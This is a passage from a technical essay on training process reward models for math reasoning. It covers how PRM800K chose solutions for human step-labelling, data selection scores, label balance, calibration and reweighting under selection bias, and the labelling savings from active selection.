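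In phase 2 of PRM800K, 13.2% of solutions reached the correct answer. OpenAI added some of these by hand, and others got in because its answer checker wrongly rejected them. OpenAI does not give the number of each, so it is unclear how much of this share was deliberate.

Correct solutions take more of a rater's time because the rater has to mark every step. In the 20-step model above, a correct solution needs 20 labels and a wrong one needs 7.2 on average, so adding one correct solution means giving up nearly three wrong ones.

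Adding right-answer solutions without sending them to raters, and marking all their steps as correct, would introduce false labels. *ProcessBench*, as described earlier, found faulty steps in many such solutions, especially on hard problems. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), Claude judged that 26.3% of right-answer solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B had flawed reasoning. By that estimate, about a quarter of these solutions would get at least one false label.

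A PRM can filter out some of the right-answer solutions that have flawed reasoning. In *Beyond Correctness*, discarding the half of the right-answer solutions that a PRM rated least consistent removed 65.9% of the flawed ones, whereas discarding a random half would have removed 50%. About 35% of the discarded solutions were flawed, compared with about 18% of those that remained. An 18% share is still too high to accept the remaining solutions without grading, but the result gives some support to sending raters the right-answer solutions that a PRM rates low. Raters would find a flaw in about one in three of these, compared with one in four if the solutions were chosen at random.

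### An experiment with mixed solutions

A mixed solution contains both correct and incorrect steps. Li and colleagues tested whether mixed solutions make better training data. They used a set of 565,096 visual-reasoning solutions, with 3.17 million steps from 38 sources. They had already found that training on random subsets of this set worked almost as well as training on all of it.

The labels came from a model. It wrote 16 continuations from each step, and the step counted as correct if at least one of them reached the right answer. This is a lenient test. If a step contains an error from which the model recovers 5% of the time, the chance that at least one of 16 continuations succeeds is

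1 − 0.95¹⁶ = 56%

so the step is more likely than not to get a positive label. By this standard, only 3.57% of the steps were wrong, and only 7.67% of the solutions were mixed.

Li and colleagues compared three subsets, each with about a quarter of the solutions:

- The random quarter had nearly the same composition as the full set, with 3.61% of its steps wrong.
- The low-success quarter consisted of the solutions in each source whose steps had the lowest average success rate. In this quarter, 12.57% of the steps were wrong.
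- The mixed quarter took mixed solutions first and filled the remaining places at random. It had 11.02% wrong steps.

At most 31% of the solutions in the mixed quarter were actually mixed, because the quarter had 141,000 places and the full set contains only about 43,000 mixed solutions.

Li and colleagues trained a process reward model (PRM) on each subset for one pass, starting from InternVL2.5-8B, a model that handles both text and images. They tested each PRM on VisualProcessBench, which has 2,866 solutions whose steps people labelled, and used F1, on a scale of 0 to 100, to measure how well it distinguished correct steps from incorrect ones. The PRM trained on the mixed quarter scored 64.70, compared with 64.18 for the low-success quarter and 63.37 for the random quarter.

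Both of the selected quarters contained about three times as many wrong steps as the random one, which probably explains much of their advantage. Wrong steps are also common in VisualProcessBench, where they make up 32% of the non-neutral steps. But the number of wrong steps cannot fully explain the results, because the low-success quarter had slightly more of them than the mixed one and did worse. Li and colleagues attribute this to false positive labels. A step counts as correct if one of 16 continuations from it succeeds, although that continuation may have succeeded only by correcting an earlier error.

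### The Balanced-Information Score

Li and colleagues combined the two qualities, a mixture of labels and reliable positive ones, in a Balanced-Information Score (BIS):

BIS = (*p* × (1 − *p*) + *α*) × *R*

Here *p* is the share of the solution's steps with a positive label, and *R* is the average success rate of those steps. If a solution has no positive steps, *R* is 1. The product *p* × (1 − *p*) is largest when half the steps have positive labels and zero for solutions whose labels are all the same. The constant *α*, set to 0.05, keeps those solutions from scoring zero.

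One of their examples gives two points on a straight line, (−5, −10) and (−3, −6), and asks where the line crosses zero. The generator set up the equations correctly and reached −6 = 2*a* − 10. It then concluded that the slope *a* was 3 instead of 2, and gave the answer as −5/3 instead of 0. The four steps before the mistake had success rates of 0.875, 0.875, 0.9375 and 0.875, and the last six steps all had zero. So *p* is 0.4, *R* is about 0.891, and

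BIS = (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.05) × 0.891 = 0.258

A solution in which every step is correct and every continuation succeeds scores only 0.05, but one with half its steps marked correct, each with a success rate of 0.1, scores 0.03. The score therefore ranks a mixed solution below a fully correct one if the mixed solution's positive labels are doubtful enough.

Li and colleagues ranked the solutions within each source and kept the same fraction from each. The table compares PRMs trained on the kept solutions with PRMs trained on random subsets of the same size, for InternVL2.5-8B and a second starting model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

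| Share of solutions | InternVL, random | InternVL, BIS | Qwen, random | Qwen, BIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 63.34 | 64.51 | 53.54 | 64.42 |
| 10% | 62.86 | 65.46 | 61.99 | 64.63 |
| 25% | 63.37 | 65.46 | 64.44 | 65.53 |
| 50% | 64.02 | 65.00 | 64.54 | 65.02 |
| All | 65.12 | 65.12 | 65.57 | 65.57 |

With InternVL, training on the best 10% of the solutions produced a slightly better PRM than training on the full set (65.46 against 65.12), while a random 10% reached 62.86. With Qwen, the best 10% fell about a point short of the full set, and the best 25% nearly matched it. The best solutions consistently beat a random selection, by the widest margin in small subsets.

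The narrow lead over the full set is less convincing. InternVL did worse on a random 10% than on a random 5%, and Qwen scored 59.82 on a random 15%, below its score on a random 10%. More data should not make a PRM worse, so differences of half a point are probably noise. The results show that a well-chosen 10% can come close to the full set, but not that it is better.

PRMs trained on selected data also did better at best-of-N selection. Li and colleagues had InternVL write 16 solutions to each problem in four sets and chose the one with the highest average step score. A PRM trained on the best quarter of the data by BIS beat one trained on a random quarter by 0.8 to 1.6 percentage points on all four sets.

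To find out which part of the score mattered, they compared several ways of choosing a quarter of the data with InternVL.

| Rule for choosing 25% | F1 |
|---|---|
| BIS | 65.46 |
| BIS with *α* = 0.08 | 64.86 |
| BIS with *α* = 0.02 | 64.84 |
| Mixed solutions first | 64.70 |
| Lowest average success rate | 64.18 |
| Random | 63.37 |
| Highest reliability (*R*) only | 62.75 |

Choosing by reliability alone did worse than choosing at random. It favours solutions in which every step is easy and correct, which suggests a training set can contain too many of them. Choosing mixed solutions first gives most of the benefit of BIS. The full score does 0.76 points better than this alone with *α* at 0.05, but only about 0.15 points better at the other two settings, so the evidence for adding the reliability term is weaker than the evidence for mixture.

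The theory behind the score also doesn't guarantee that a high-scoring solution has uncertain steps. Li and colleagues show that *p* × (1 − *p*) is a good estimate of how mixed a solution would be under an ideal PRM's probabilities, but this mixture is only an upper limit on the average uncertainty of the steps. A solution with five obviously right steps and five obviously wrong ones is as mixed as possible, yet none of its steps is uncertain. The straight-line example is close to this, since a competent PRM should easily detect the algebra error.

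### Using the score with human raters

Calculating BIS requires the labels of every step, so a project can do it only after grading. BIS therefore saves training time but doesn't reduce grading, which is the expensive part of a project with human raters.

Before grading, a project has only predicted labels, and taking them from the current PRM, the obvious source, would rank the most useful solutions near the bottom. Suppose a wrong solution has ten steps and the PRM rates each of them at 0.98. All the predicted labels are positive, so its BIS is 0.05 × 0.98, or 0.049. Another solution has four steps at 0.98, an obvious error at step five, and low ratings from there on. Its BIS is 0.29 × 0.98, or 0.284. The predicted score ranks the second solution higher, although the PRM has already found its error, whereas OpenAI's rule would select the first.

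Continuations written by the generator give better predictions because they don't depend on the PRM. In the ball-exchange problem, few continuations would reach 1/3 after the faulty count, so the success rate would drop at that step. At 16 continuations per step, a typical solution in Li and colleagues' data would need about 90 continuations. The method also requires an answer key, which already identifies most of the flawed solutions. It might be more useful for solutions with correct final answers, where a sudden drop in the success rate could point to a faulty step that the answer key misses.

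The first-error rule causes a further difficulty. The straight-line solution has four positive labels and six negative ones because the labels continue after the mistake. A human rater would stop at step five, which makes *p* 0.8 instead of 0.4. In general, if the first mistake is at step *m*, the mixture term becomes

(*m* − 1) / *m*²

This is 0.25 when *m* is 2, 0.16 when it is 5 and 0.09 when it is 10. The score would therefore favour solutions that go wrong early, even though each flawed solution contains just one first mistake. There is no obvious reason to think an error at step two is more useful for training a PRM than one at step ten. Human labels also provide no success rate for calculating *R*. Agreement between raters could replace it, but only if several people graded each solution.

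Mixed solutions are also much easier to find in human-labeled math data. Under the first-error rule, every flawed solution is mixed unless its first step is wrong. About 86% of the solutions in PRM800K have wrong answers, so most of the dataset is probably mixed, compared with 7.67% of the visual-reasoning set. OpenAI's rule can find such solutions before raters grade them.

Difficulty may still help a project choose problems. In Li and colleagues' data, sources of medium difficulty had the most mixed and reliable solutions. Nearly every step was correct on the easiest sources, and there were few reliable correct steps on the hardest. A project with an answer key can measure difficulty from the generator's success rate before rating starts.

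### Changing the step balance without choosing different solutions

A project can also adjust the step balance after grading. Wang and colleagues, who used automatic labels, duplicated the flawed solutions in their PRM's training data. This raised the PRM's score only slightly, from 74.8 to 75.2. Duplication requires no further grading, but it gives the PRM no new examples of errors.

Agrawal and colleagues train on pairs instead. Each pair consists of a correct step and a wrong one that follow the same beginning of a solution, so positive and negative examples are equal in number however unbalanced the original labels are. If *r*₁ is the PRM's score for the correct step and *r*₂ its score for the wrong one, the penalty is

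−log *σ*(*r*₁ − *r*₂)

where *σ* is the function that converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The penalty is large when the wrong step scores higher. PRM800K supplied about 26,000 such pairs, and the premature steps described earlier brought the total to about 220,000.

These pairs are possible because OpenAI's raters sometimes marked several alternatives for the same step. Asking raters for one more label at the first mistake might therefore be an efficient way to collect balanced data, since they have already read everything before it. But the extra label would add little information if the alternatives were nearly identical, as they often were in phase 1.

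Agrawal and colleagues attribute PRMs' tendency to accept wrong steps to the surplus of positive labels, but their comparison does not fully support this. GPT-4o, a general model rather than a trained PRM, shows the same tendency, recognising 83% of correct steps and 58% of wrong ones. GenPRM-7B recognised only 52% of correct steps but 74% of wrong ones. The label balance may contribute, but other causes must matter too.

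### The missing test with human labels

No published study appears to have varied the share of correct solutions while keeping the number of human labels fixed. *PSPO* (2024) deliberately balanced its human step labels but did not compare different balances. Most of the steps from its main generator, GPT-3.5, were correct, so the team added steps from other models, including Abel-7b, to get more negative ones. Adding models changes the mix of generators as well as the balance, so a PRM could learn to associate the added models' styles with mistakes.

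PRM800K is large enough for a first test without new grading. About 10,600 of its 75,000 solutions reach the correct answer, so a researcher could build sets of 20,000 solutions with correct shares from zero to one half. Each set would need the same number of step labels, because correct solutions usually have more of them. The correct solutions would not be a representative sample, since some were added by hand and others were included only because the checker had rejected them. But the test would still show whether a PRM trained with no correct solutions does as badly as predicted above, and whether raising the correct share beyond PRM800K's 14.2% helps further.

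## How selection skews the trained reward model

A PRM's scores are meant to be probabilities, and it learns them from the solutions that raters graded. If a project deliberately chose mostly wrong solutions, the PRM learns the share of right solutions in that graded set, which may be much lower than the share among the solutions it scores later. In PRM800K, only 14.2% of the solutions reach the right answer.

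### Correcting for a different base rate

Statisticians have a standard correction for this. The log-odds of a probability *p* are log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which is zero at 0.5, negative below it and positive above it. Let *π* be the share of correct solutions in training and *π*′ the share in use. The corrected score *p*′ then satisfies

log-odds(*p*′) = log-odds(*p*) + log-odds(*π*′) − log-odds(*π*)

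Suppose 14.2% of the solutions the PRM was trained on are correct, but 50% of those it scores in use are. The log-odds of 0.142 are −1.80 and those of 0.5 are zero, so the correction adds 1.80 to every score's log-odds. A solution that the PRM scores at 0.30 has log-odds of −0.85. Adding 1.80 gives 0.95, or a probability of about 0.72, so the solution is probably correct even though its uncorrected score implies that it is probably wrong.

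The correction assumes that selection depended only on whether a solution was right. If so, the right solutions in the graded set resemble right solutions in general, the wrong ones resemble wrong solutions in general, and only the proportions differ. OpenAI's rule breaks this assumption because it picks wrong solutions that the PRM scores highly.

Suppose a pool contains 500 right and 500 wrong solutions, and the PRM can only tell convincing solutions from unconvincing ones. A project grades 86 convincing wrong solutions and 14 convincing right ones.

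| | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing solutions in the pool | 450 | 100 | 82% |
| Unconvincing solutions in the pool | 50 | 400 | 11% |
| Convincing solutions graded | 14 | 86 | 14% |
| Unconvincing solutions graded | 0 | 0 | – |

A PRM that learned these frequencies would score a convincing solution at 0.14. The correction raises the score to 0.50, still below the true figure of 0.82. Unconvincing solutions get no new labels, so the PRM has to rely on earlier training or guess.

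In general, selection shifts the log-odds for each kind of solution by

log(*s*₁ / *s*₀)

where *s*₁ is the chance that a right solution of that kind is graded and *s*₀ the chance for a wrong one. If selection depends only on the label, this ratio is the same for every kind of solution. Here it is 0.036 for convincing solutions, which gives a shift of −3.3, and undefined for unconvincing ones. The example exaggerates the problem, since a real PRM can learn from the labels to separate many convincing mistakes from sound work. The skew remains in whatever it still can't tell apart.

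### Rankings, thresholds and rewards

Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, so adding the same amount to the log-odds of every solution does not change which one it picks. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, make the same point about any change that preserves the order of the scores.

An uneven shift can make the PRM rank solutions incorrectly. If the PRM in the example kept its 0.11 score from earlier training for unconvincing solutions but scored convincing ones at 0.14, a little noise in the scores would be enough to put the wrong solution first. The true probabilities are 0.11 for unconvincing solutions and 0.82 for convincing ones.

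Even a constant shift in scores matters when a system compares them with a fixed threshold. A system that answers only when its best solution scores at least 0.5 would withhold the solution scored 0.30, which has a 72% chance of being right. Uesato and colleagues instead chose what share of problems the system could decline and set the threshold to match. With their PRM, declining 30% of problems cut the error rate on the rest from 14.1% to 2.7%. If the system picks each solution by best-of-N, a constant shift doesn't change which problems it declines under this method, because the same problems still have the lowest scores.

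That protection fails if the shift differs between problems, as it probably does when a project grades a fixed number of solutions per problem, most of them wrong. Easy and hard problems then have about the same share of right solutions in the training data, so the PRM can't learn from the labels which problems the generator usually solves. Suppose the share is 14.2% for both the class-average problem, where the generator's success rate is 93.5%, and the trigonometry problem, where it is 0.1%. Correcting for the shift would change a score of 0.30 to 0.97 on the first problem and 0.003 on the second. The correction doesn't change rankings within each problem, but comparisons of uncorrected scores between the two problems mean little.

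Uesato and colleagues used weighted voting instead of best-of-N. They added up the scores of all the solutions that reached each final answer, chose the answer with the largest total, and then took its highest-scoring solution. With this method, even a constant shift can change which answer wins, and therefore the error rate. Suppose one solution reaches answer A with a score of 0.90 and three reach answer B with 0.25 each. A wins by 0.90 to 0.75. After the correction, A's solution scores 0.98 and each of B's scores 0.67, so B wins by 2.00 to 0.98.

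Some systems use scores to decide how many solutions to sample. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the number of attempts needed for a chance *C* of at least one success is

log(1 − *C*) / log(1 − *p*)

rounded up. For a 99% chance, this is four attempts when *p* is 0.72 and 13 when it is 0.30, so a PRM that is too pessimistic wastes computation. Optimism costs accuracy instead. Park and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.2-1B on 500 MATH problems. With an uncorrected PRM that overrated the model's chances, the system drew about one sample per problem and solved 22.8%, compared with 47.6% when it always drew 64. After recalibration it drew about 41 on average and solved 46.2%.

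In reinforcement learning, the PRM's scores are the rewards, and a shift in log-odds changes the gaps between them. For example, if the correction raises two solutions' scores from 0.30 and 0.60 to 0.72 and 0.90, the gap shrinks from 0.30 to 0.18. If training also rewards something else, such as brevity or a correct final answer, the skew changes how much weight the PRM's scores have relative to that reward.

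### Step scores and long solutions

OpenAI's solution score is the product of its step scores, so skew in each step's score also affects the solution score. The table shows the product under two kinds of skew for a four-step solution whose steps each score 0.95 before skew and a 20-step solution whose steps each score 0.99.

| | 4 steps at 0.95 | 20 steps at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| No skew | 0.815 | 0.818 |
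| The odds of every step halved | 0.670 | 0.670 |
| Every step score 0.02 lower | 0.748 | 0.544 |

Lowering every step's score by 0.02 barely changes the short solution's overall score but sharply lowers the long one's, because it triples the chance of error at each of its 20 steps. Halving the odds that each step is correct roughly doubles the chance of error at every step in both solutions, so they still score about the same.

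A PRM that learned the graded frequencies perfectly would follow neither pattern. In the ten-step model of the previous section, a fall in the share of correct solutions from 50% to 14.2% multiplies the odds of a mistake by 1.8 at the first step, 2.3 at the fifth and 6 at the tenth. The product of the step probabilities then shifts by the same amount whatever the solution's length. Selection penalizes long solutions only if it makes the PRM rate steps in general as more likely to be wrong, and nobody has measured whether it does.

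The model also predicts that most of the distrust falls on the last step. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* reports a similar pattern in several open PRMs, which often gave their lowest score to the final step, where the answer usually is. Whether step scores are combined by taking their product or their minimum, the lowest score largely determines which solution wins, so these PRMs were mostly scoring answers instead of reasoning. Selection may not be the cause, since PRMs can learn this pattern from other data. But a project that trains on selected solutions could easily check which steps its PRM scores lowest.

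### OpenAI's PRM erred in the other direction

Lightman and colleagues found that their large PRM, trained on PRM800K, slightly favoured positive labels, although the base-rate argument implies that it should be too harsh. When they used it to label solutions for smaller models, they therefore counted a step as wrong if the PRM gave a negative label more than a 20% probability, rather than 50%. One such step was enough to fail the whole solution. They call the threshold arbitrary, so its distance from 50% does not measure how far off the PRM was.

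They do not explain the bias, so what follows is conjecture. Selection may make a PRM only slightly harsher about individual steps, so that other influences can outweigh this effect. In the 20-step model used earlier, grading only wrong solutions lowers the share of positive step labels from 90% to 86%, a much smaller change than the drop in the share of correct solutions. Raters may also have accepted subtle errors, which would teach the PRM to accept them too. Finally, the bias may have come from using solutions by OpenAI's small generator. If that model made more mistakes per step than the one that generated the training data, the PRM would look too generous.

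PRMs not trained on solutions chosen by OpenAI's rule also tend to be optimistic. Park and colleagues compared scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B with how often a model went on to reach the right answer. The PRM usually overestimated the chance of success, most of all for weak models and hard problems. They measured the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted and actual success when predictions are grouped by confidence. For Qwen-2.5-7B, this error was 0.10 on MATH problems and 0.35 on AIME problems.

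Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, divide this kind of error into two parts:

*r* − *q*₂ = (*r* − *q*₁) + (*q*₁ − *q*₂)

The process reward model (PRM) estimates the chance that a generator will finish a solution correctly. Its score can be wrong for the generator in use because the PRM's estimate is inaccurate even for the generator used for labelling, or because the two generators have different chances of success. When the generator stayed the same and the problems were familiar, the errors were centred on zero. With a weaker generator, the scores were mostly too high. Human step labels avoid much of the error from changing generators but don't remove the PRM's own error.

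Selection may still have an effect. A PRM trained on randomly chosen solutions might have been even more optimistic, but OpenAI did not train one on human labels for comparison.

### Why an ORM suffers more

Lightman and colleagues warn against training an ORM on PRM800K's solutions alone, because so many have wrong answers. They trained theirs on 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem instead. Training on both sets together did not produce a better ORM.

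An ORM is more vulnerable to this skew than a PRM because of how it is labeled. OpenAI trained its ORM to predict the outcome of the whole solution at every token. If a convincing solution first goes wrong at step nine, a PRM gets eight positive labels and one negative, while an ORM gets a negative target throughout, including on the eight sound steps. If about 86% of the solutions are wrong, an ORM would learn that sound work usually ends in a wrong answer, and it could reach about 86% accuracy by rejecting every solution.

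An ORM trained on random samples can learn to judge individual steps, even though its labels only mark whether the final answer is correct. The ORM that Uesato and colleagues trained agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but agreed with the final-answer labels used to train it only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognising sound steps was easier for the model than working out the answer. Training data in which many sound steps have negative targets would probably weaken that ability.

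### Blind spots and unreliable labels

A shift in scores can be corrected if someone measures it, but a kind of solution that raters never saw is harder to correct for. Under OpenAI's rule, the solutions missing are mainly those that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. Uesato and colleagues give an example in which Sam wants to sell 120 crates of bread in a week and sells 20, 15, 12 and 18. The model adds these up to 55 instead of 65, and subtracts 55 from 120 to get 65. It then treats 65 as the number sold and subtracts it from 120, so the two mistakes cancel and it correctly says that Sam missed the target by 55 crates.

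The rule would discard this solution unread. Raters also find such solutions harder to judge. In the DeepMind project, two raters marked some of the same solutions. On the training problems, they agreed on the first mistake 92% of the time. In the evaluation, where every solution had a right answer, they agreed 87% of the time on whether the reasoning was correct throughout. The percentages are close, but chance agreement is much more likely in the second task. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

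*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.915 for the training problems and 0.34 for the evaluation. Raters agreed on 87% of the evaluation solutions, but the kappa implies that they would have agreed on about 80% by chance. Chance agreement was this high because most of the solutions were sound and raters usually said so. If both raters flagged errors equally often, each flagged about 11% of the solutions, and both flagged only about a quarter of those that at least one flagged.

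Uesato and colleagues suggest that a wrong answer often comes from one clear mistake, while a mistake that doesn't change the answer can be subtle. They also removed raters with low agreement based on the same problems they used to measure the 92% agreement, so that figure is slightly too high. Some disagreements are trivial. For example, one rater marked a correct solution as wrong because it contained a blank step.

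Selecting wrong-answer solutions therefore also gives raters the solutions they label most reliably, an advantage the base-rate argument doesn't cover. Filling the gap with right-answer solutions costs more per solution, because a single rater's verdict on a subtle fault is weak evidence and a project would need at least two.

### Data tied to its selector

The PRM800K labels will probably stay in use longer than the PRM that chose the solutions. *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* (2023) cites Settles's warning that a dataset built with one model's help may be less useful to a different kind of model. With step labels, a new PRM may already detect the errors that the old one missed, but miss errors in solutions that were never selected for grading.

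In *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018) tested this on two language tasks. One model chose which examples to label, usually those it was least certain about, and a second model trained on them. They compared the results with those from training on the same number of random examples, averaging over ten runs.

The first task was to classify texts, for instance as objective or subjective. Training a model on data it had chosen itself beat training it on random data in 60.9% of cases. When a different model had chosen the data, this fell to 37.5%, so random examples were usually better. On one dataset, a recurrent neural network trained on a fifth of the pool reached 86.7% accuracy with random examples, 87.6% with its own choices, and 86.3% and 85.8% with examples chosen by two other types of model.

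The second task, finding names of people, places and organisations in text, gave better results. Selected data consistently beat random data, even when one model selected the data and another was trained on it. In one case, a model scored 73.8 when trained on random sentences, 75.5 on sentences it had selected and 75.4 on sentences another model had selected. Step labelling is similar in that each selected item carries a sequence of labels instead of one, but this is only weak evidence that it would give similar results. *Towards Computationally Feasible Deep Active Learning* (2022) used one of the same name-finding datasets with newer pretrained language models and found that BERT and ELECTRA, though similar in size and ability, could not replace each other as selectors.

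PRM800K transferred fairly well in the earlier results with Qwen-based PRMs, but we can't tell from them whether random solutions graded by the same raters would have transferred better. OpenAI's rule may also depend less on its selector than an uncertainty-based rule would, because one of its two criteria, a wrong final answer, doesn't depend on any PRM.

### Grading a random slice

The most direct remedy is to send raters some solutions chosen at random from the whole pool. This shows how often the PRM is wrong in ordinary use and gives every kind of solution some chance of being graded. *ProcessBench* found faulty reasoning in 18.8% of MATH solutions with correct final answers. At that rate, if half of the randomly chosen solutions have correct answers, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 94 that reach the correct answer through faulty reasoning.

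The slice takes up rater time. If a project the size of PRM800K set aside 10% of its places, raters would grade 7,500 solutions for the slice, and the PRM would learn little from many of them. Random solutions also take longer to grade because more of them are correct. In the 20-step model, a random solution needs 8.8 labels on average, compared with 7.2 for a wrong one. The difference is larger when the generator is strong.

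In OpenAI's small-scale test, 20% of the places were open to solutions with right answers, but unconvincing ones still had little chance of being selected, so this 20% was not a random sample.

### Reweighting the graded solutions

A project can also keep the selected data and give each solution a different weight in training. A solution that was very likely to be selected counts for less, and one that was unlikely to be selected counts for more. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derive weights that make the average loss on the selected data an unbiased estimate of the average over the pool. If *N* is the size of the pool, *M* the number selected and *q* the probability of choosing a given example on draw *m*, its weight is

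*v* = 1 + ((*N* − *M*) / (*N* − *m*)) × (1 / ((*N* − *m* + 1) × *q*) − 1)

Random selection gives every example a weight of 1. In a pool of 1,000 from which raters grade 100, an example that is four times as likely as average to be chosen first gets a weight of 0.32, and one that is half as likely as average gets 1.90.

The method requires every example in the pool to have some chance of selection. OpenAI's rule gives no chance to the right-answer solutions it discards, so they have no labels to weight. Farquhar and colleagues suggest choosing at random with a small probability *ε* and following the usual rule the rest of the time, which amounts to adding a random slice.

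But a strict ranking combined with a small random slice gives extreme weights. Suppose *ε* is 10%, so about 90 of the 100 graded solutions come from the top of the ranking and ten are random. By the formula for the first draw, each of the 90 gets a weight of about 0.1 and each of the ten about 9.1. The effective number of labels, calculated as in the discussion of changing generators, is then only about 12 solutions' worth. This is a rough measure, but the weights clearly undo most of what the ranking was meant to achieve. A softer rule that favours convincing mistakes without always taking the top ones would lose less of that benefit. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the chance of selection were exactly proportional to the loss, the weighted average would equal the pool's average.

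Their experiments also give a reason not to reweight. The weights improved linear regression, because a few unusual points can pull the whole fitted line out of place, but they usually made results slightly worse for neural networks that classified images. Selected examples are harder than average, so they make the measured loss too high, while overfitting makes it too low. These errors partly cancel, so removing only one can do harm. *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not* (2021) gives the same account of the cancellation. The image classifiers were tiny compared with a PRM and trained on few examples, so the result may not carry over, but it is a reason to test the weights before relying on them.

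### Learning the weights

*DreamPRM-1.5* (Cao and Xie, 2025) learns a weight for each training example instead of calculating it from the example's chance of selection. Training alternates between two levels. The lower level trains the PRM on the weighted examples. The upper level uses the PRM to score solutions from a separate meta set, then adjusts the weights so that the scores better match whether each answer was right. One version stores a weight for each example. Another predicts the weights with a small network, which works better on large datasets.

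The PRM was trained on automatically labelled problems that combine text and images, then used to choose among eight answers from GPT-5-mini. The table gives accuracy on MMMU, a set of college-level questions.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, one answer | 80.0 |
| PRM without selection or weights | 79.1 |
| PRM with a fixed selection of examples | 80.2 |
| PRM with one weight per source dataset | 81.2 |
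| Majority vote | 81.4 |
| PRM with a predicted weight per example | 83.6 |
| PRM with a stored weight per example | 84.6 |

The PRM without weights was worse than no PRM, and the stored weights added 5.5 points. Cao and Xie also used MMMU problems to choose settings such as the number of training examples, so the reported gain may be somewhat too large. On R-Bench-V, whose problems differ from those in the meta set, the predicted weights raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3%.

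The meta set needs an answer key but no raters, so the method suits a project that has spent its grading budget. The meta set must resemble the problems on which the PRM will be used. When Cao and Xie deliberately used test problems as the meta set, accuracy came close to the highest possible with eight answers, and they attribute most of the gap in normal use to the difference between the meta set and the test set. Training can also diverge or oscillate, so they had to limit the weights, train the PRM briefly beforehand and match the speed of the two levels. The stored weights did worse with 100,000 examples (81.2%) than in a smaller test with 10,000 (83.8%).

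Another drawback for human step labels is that the weights are optimised to predict right answers, so they would not favour examples that teach a PRM to reject a right answer with bad reasoning. They also cannot add back solutions that raters never graded.

### Recalibrating the scores

If the ranking is good and only the size of the scores is wrong, a project can adjust the scores after training. The simplest way is to score a random set of solutions, check their answers, and fit two numbers *a* and *b* so that

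log-odds(*p*′) = *a* + *b* × log-odds(*p*)

matches the share that are right. With *b* fixed at 1, this is the base-rate correction with a measured shift instead of an assumed one. It needs an answer key and some computation but no raters. It also treats faulty solutions with right answers as correct.

One adjustment for all solutions may not be enough. Park and colleagues tried temperature scaling, which rescales every log-odds value by the same factor, and two other standard methods. These helped when a PRM scored nearly everything too high, as with weak generators, but often failed on the harder AIME problems. Park and colleagues instead retrained the PRM's output layer on solutions to 500 randomly chosen MATH problems. They estimated the chance of success from each step by generating many continuations. The new layer predicts a range for this chance, including a cautious lower estimate.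 Calibration error fell from 0.28 to 0.09 for Llama-3.2-1B on MATH and from 0.35 to 0.10 for Qwen-2.5-7B on the AIME.

*Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) uses a different statistical method for the same purpose. It reduced calibration error overall, except where the PRM was already well calibrated. Both methods estimate whether a particular generator will eventually succeed, so a project has to repeat the calibration when it changes generator. They are also less suited to a PRM meant to predict whether a step is correct.

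Qiao and colleagues combine several PRM outputs, giving more weight first to those that best explain held-out labels and then to the lower scores. The second step helps if the PRM is too optimistic, as most seem to be. If selection had made the PRM too harsh, lowering the scores further would increase the error, so a project should first measure whether its PRM scores too high or too low.

### Testing on solutions chosen at random

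A project needs a test set that the selector did not shape, whatever it does to its training data. OpenAI ran best-of-N on randomly sampled solutions, so its test results reflect what the generator normally writes. Best-of-N requires only an answer key and computation, but it does not detect a constant shift in the scores, and it counts a right answer with bad reasoning as a success. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* therefore recommends also testing whether a PRM can locate errors.

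Testing a model's reasoning requires human raters, and can take more grading than its training data did. Uesato and colleagues had two raters check 200 solutions with correct answers from each of ten models, about 4,000 readings in all. One of the systems they evaluated included a PRM trained on only 1,560 graded solutions. Even so, an error rate of 3.5% measured on 200 solutions has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish it from the 4.4% they found for the ORM.

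Active selection can reduce this cost if the project records each solution's chance of selection and reweights the results. Without the weights, a test set of difficult solutions would make the PRM look worse than it is. Farquhar and colleagues recommend their weights more strongly for testing than for training, because a finished model is not fitted to the test data, so there is no overfitting for the selection bias to offset.

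## How much labelling effort selection saves

Lightman and colleagues estimated that choosing solutions with a reward model was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing them at random, which is the figure usually cited for the saving. Their experiment involved no human raters, and it measured the saving in solutions rather than hours of labelling.

### The experiment behind the 2.6-fold estimate

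To compare selection with random choice cheaply, Lightman and colleagues used the small models described earlier, with their large PRM standing in for the raters. The experiment had three stages:

1. They trained a small selector on one solution to each problem.
2. The selector scored 1,000 solutions to each problem, and they chose N of these. The wrong-answer solutions that the selector rated highest filled 80% of the places. The highest-rated solutions among all the rest, right or wrong, filled the other 20%.
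3. The large PRM labelled the chosen solutions up to the first mistake, and they trained a new PRM, larger than the selector, on those labels.

For example, suppose N is 10 and 700 of the 1,000 solutions to a problem are wrong. The method first picks the eight most convincing wrong solutions, then the two most convincing of the remaining 992. Those two will usually be right if the selector is reasonably good. The 20% share therefore works as a loose quota for right answers, meant to stop wrong ones from dominating the data.

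They repeated this with training sets of different sizes, up to 200 solutions per problem, and did the same with randomly chosen solutions. They tested each PRM by best-of-500 and averaged the results over three runs. In his talk about the project, Lightman described the PRMs trained on selected data as "a little bit better, but not a lot better".

The experiment tested the wrong-answer filter, which needs only an answer key, together with the selector's ranking. A third training set of randomly picked wrong solutions would have shown how much the selector's scores added, but the published comparison doesn't include one.

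The selector also needed labels of its own, for one solution per problem, and these reduce the saving if a project can't reuse them. A project that used ten selected solutions per problem would label 11 in total instead of 26 random ones, a 2.4-fold saving. With one selected solution per problem, it would label two instead of 2.6, a 1.3-fold saving.

### What a ratio of slopes means

Lightman and colleagues got the figure of 2.6 by fitting a line to each set of results and comparing the slopes. They don't give the equations of the lines or a margin of error. The ratio's meaning depends on how accuracy grows with the amount of data.

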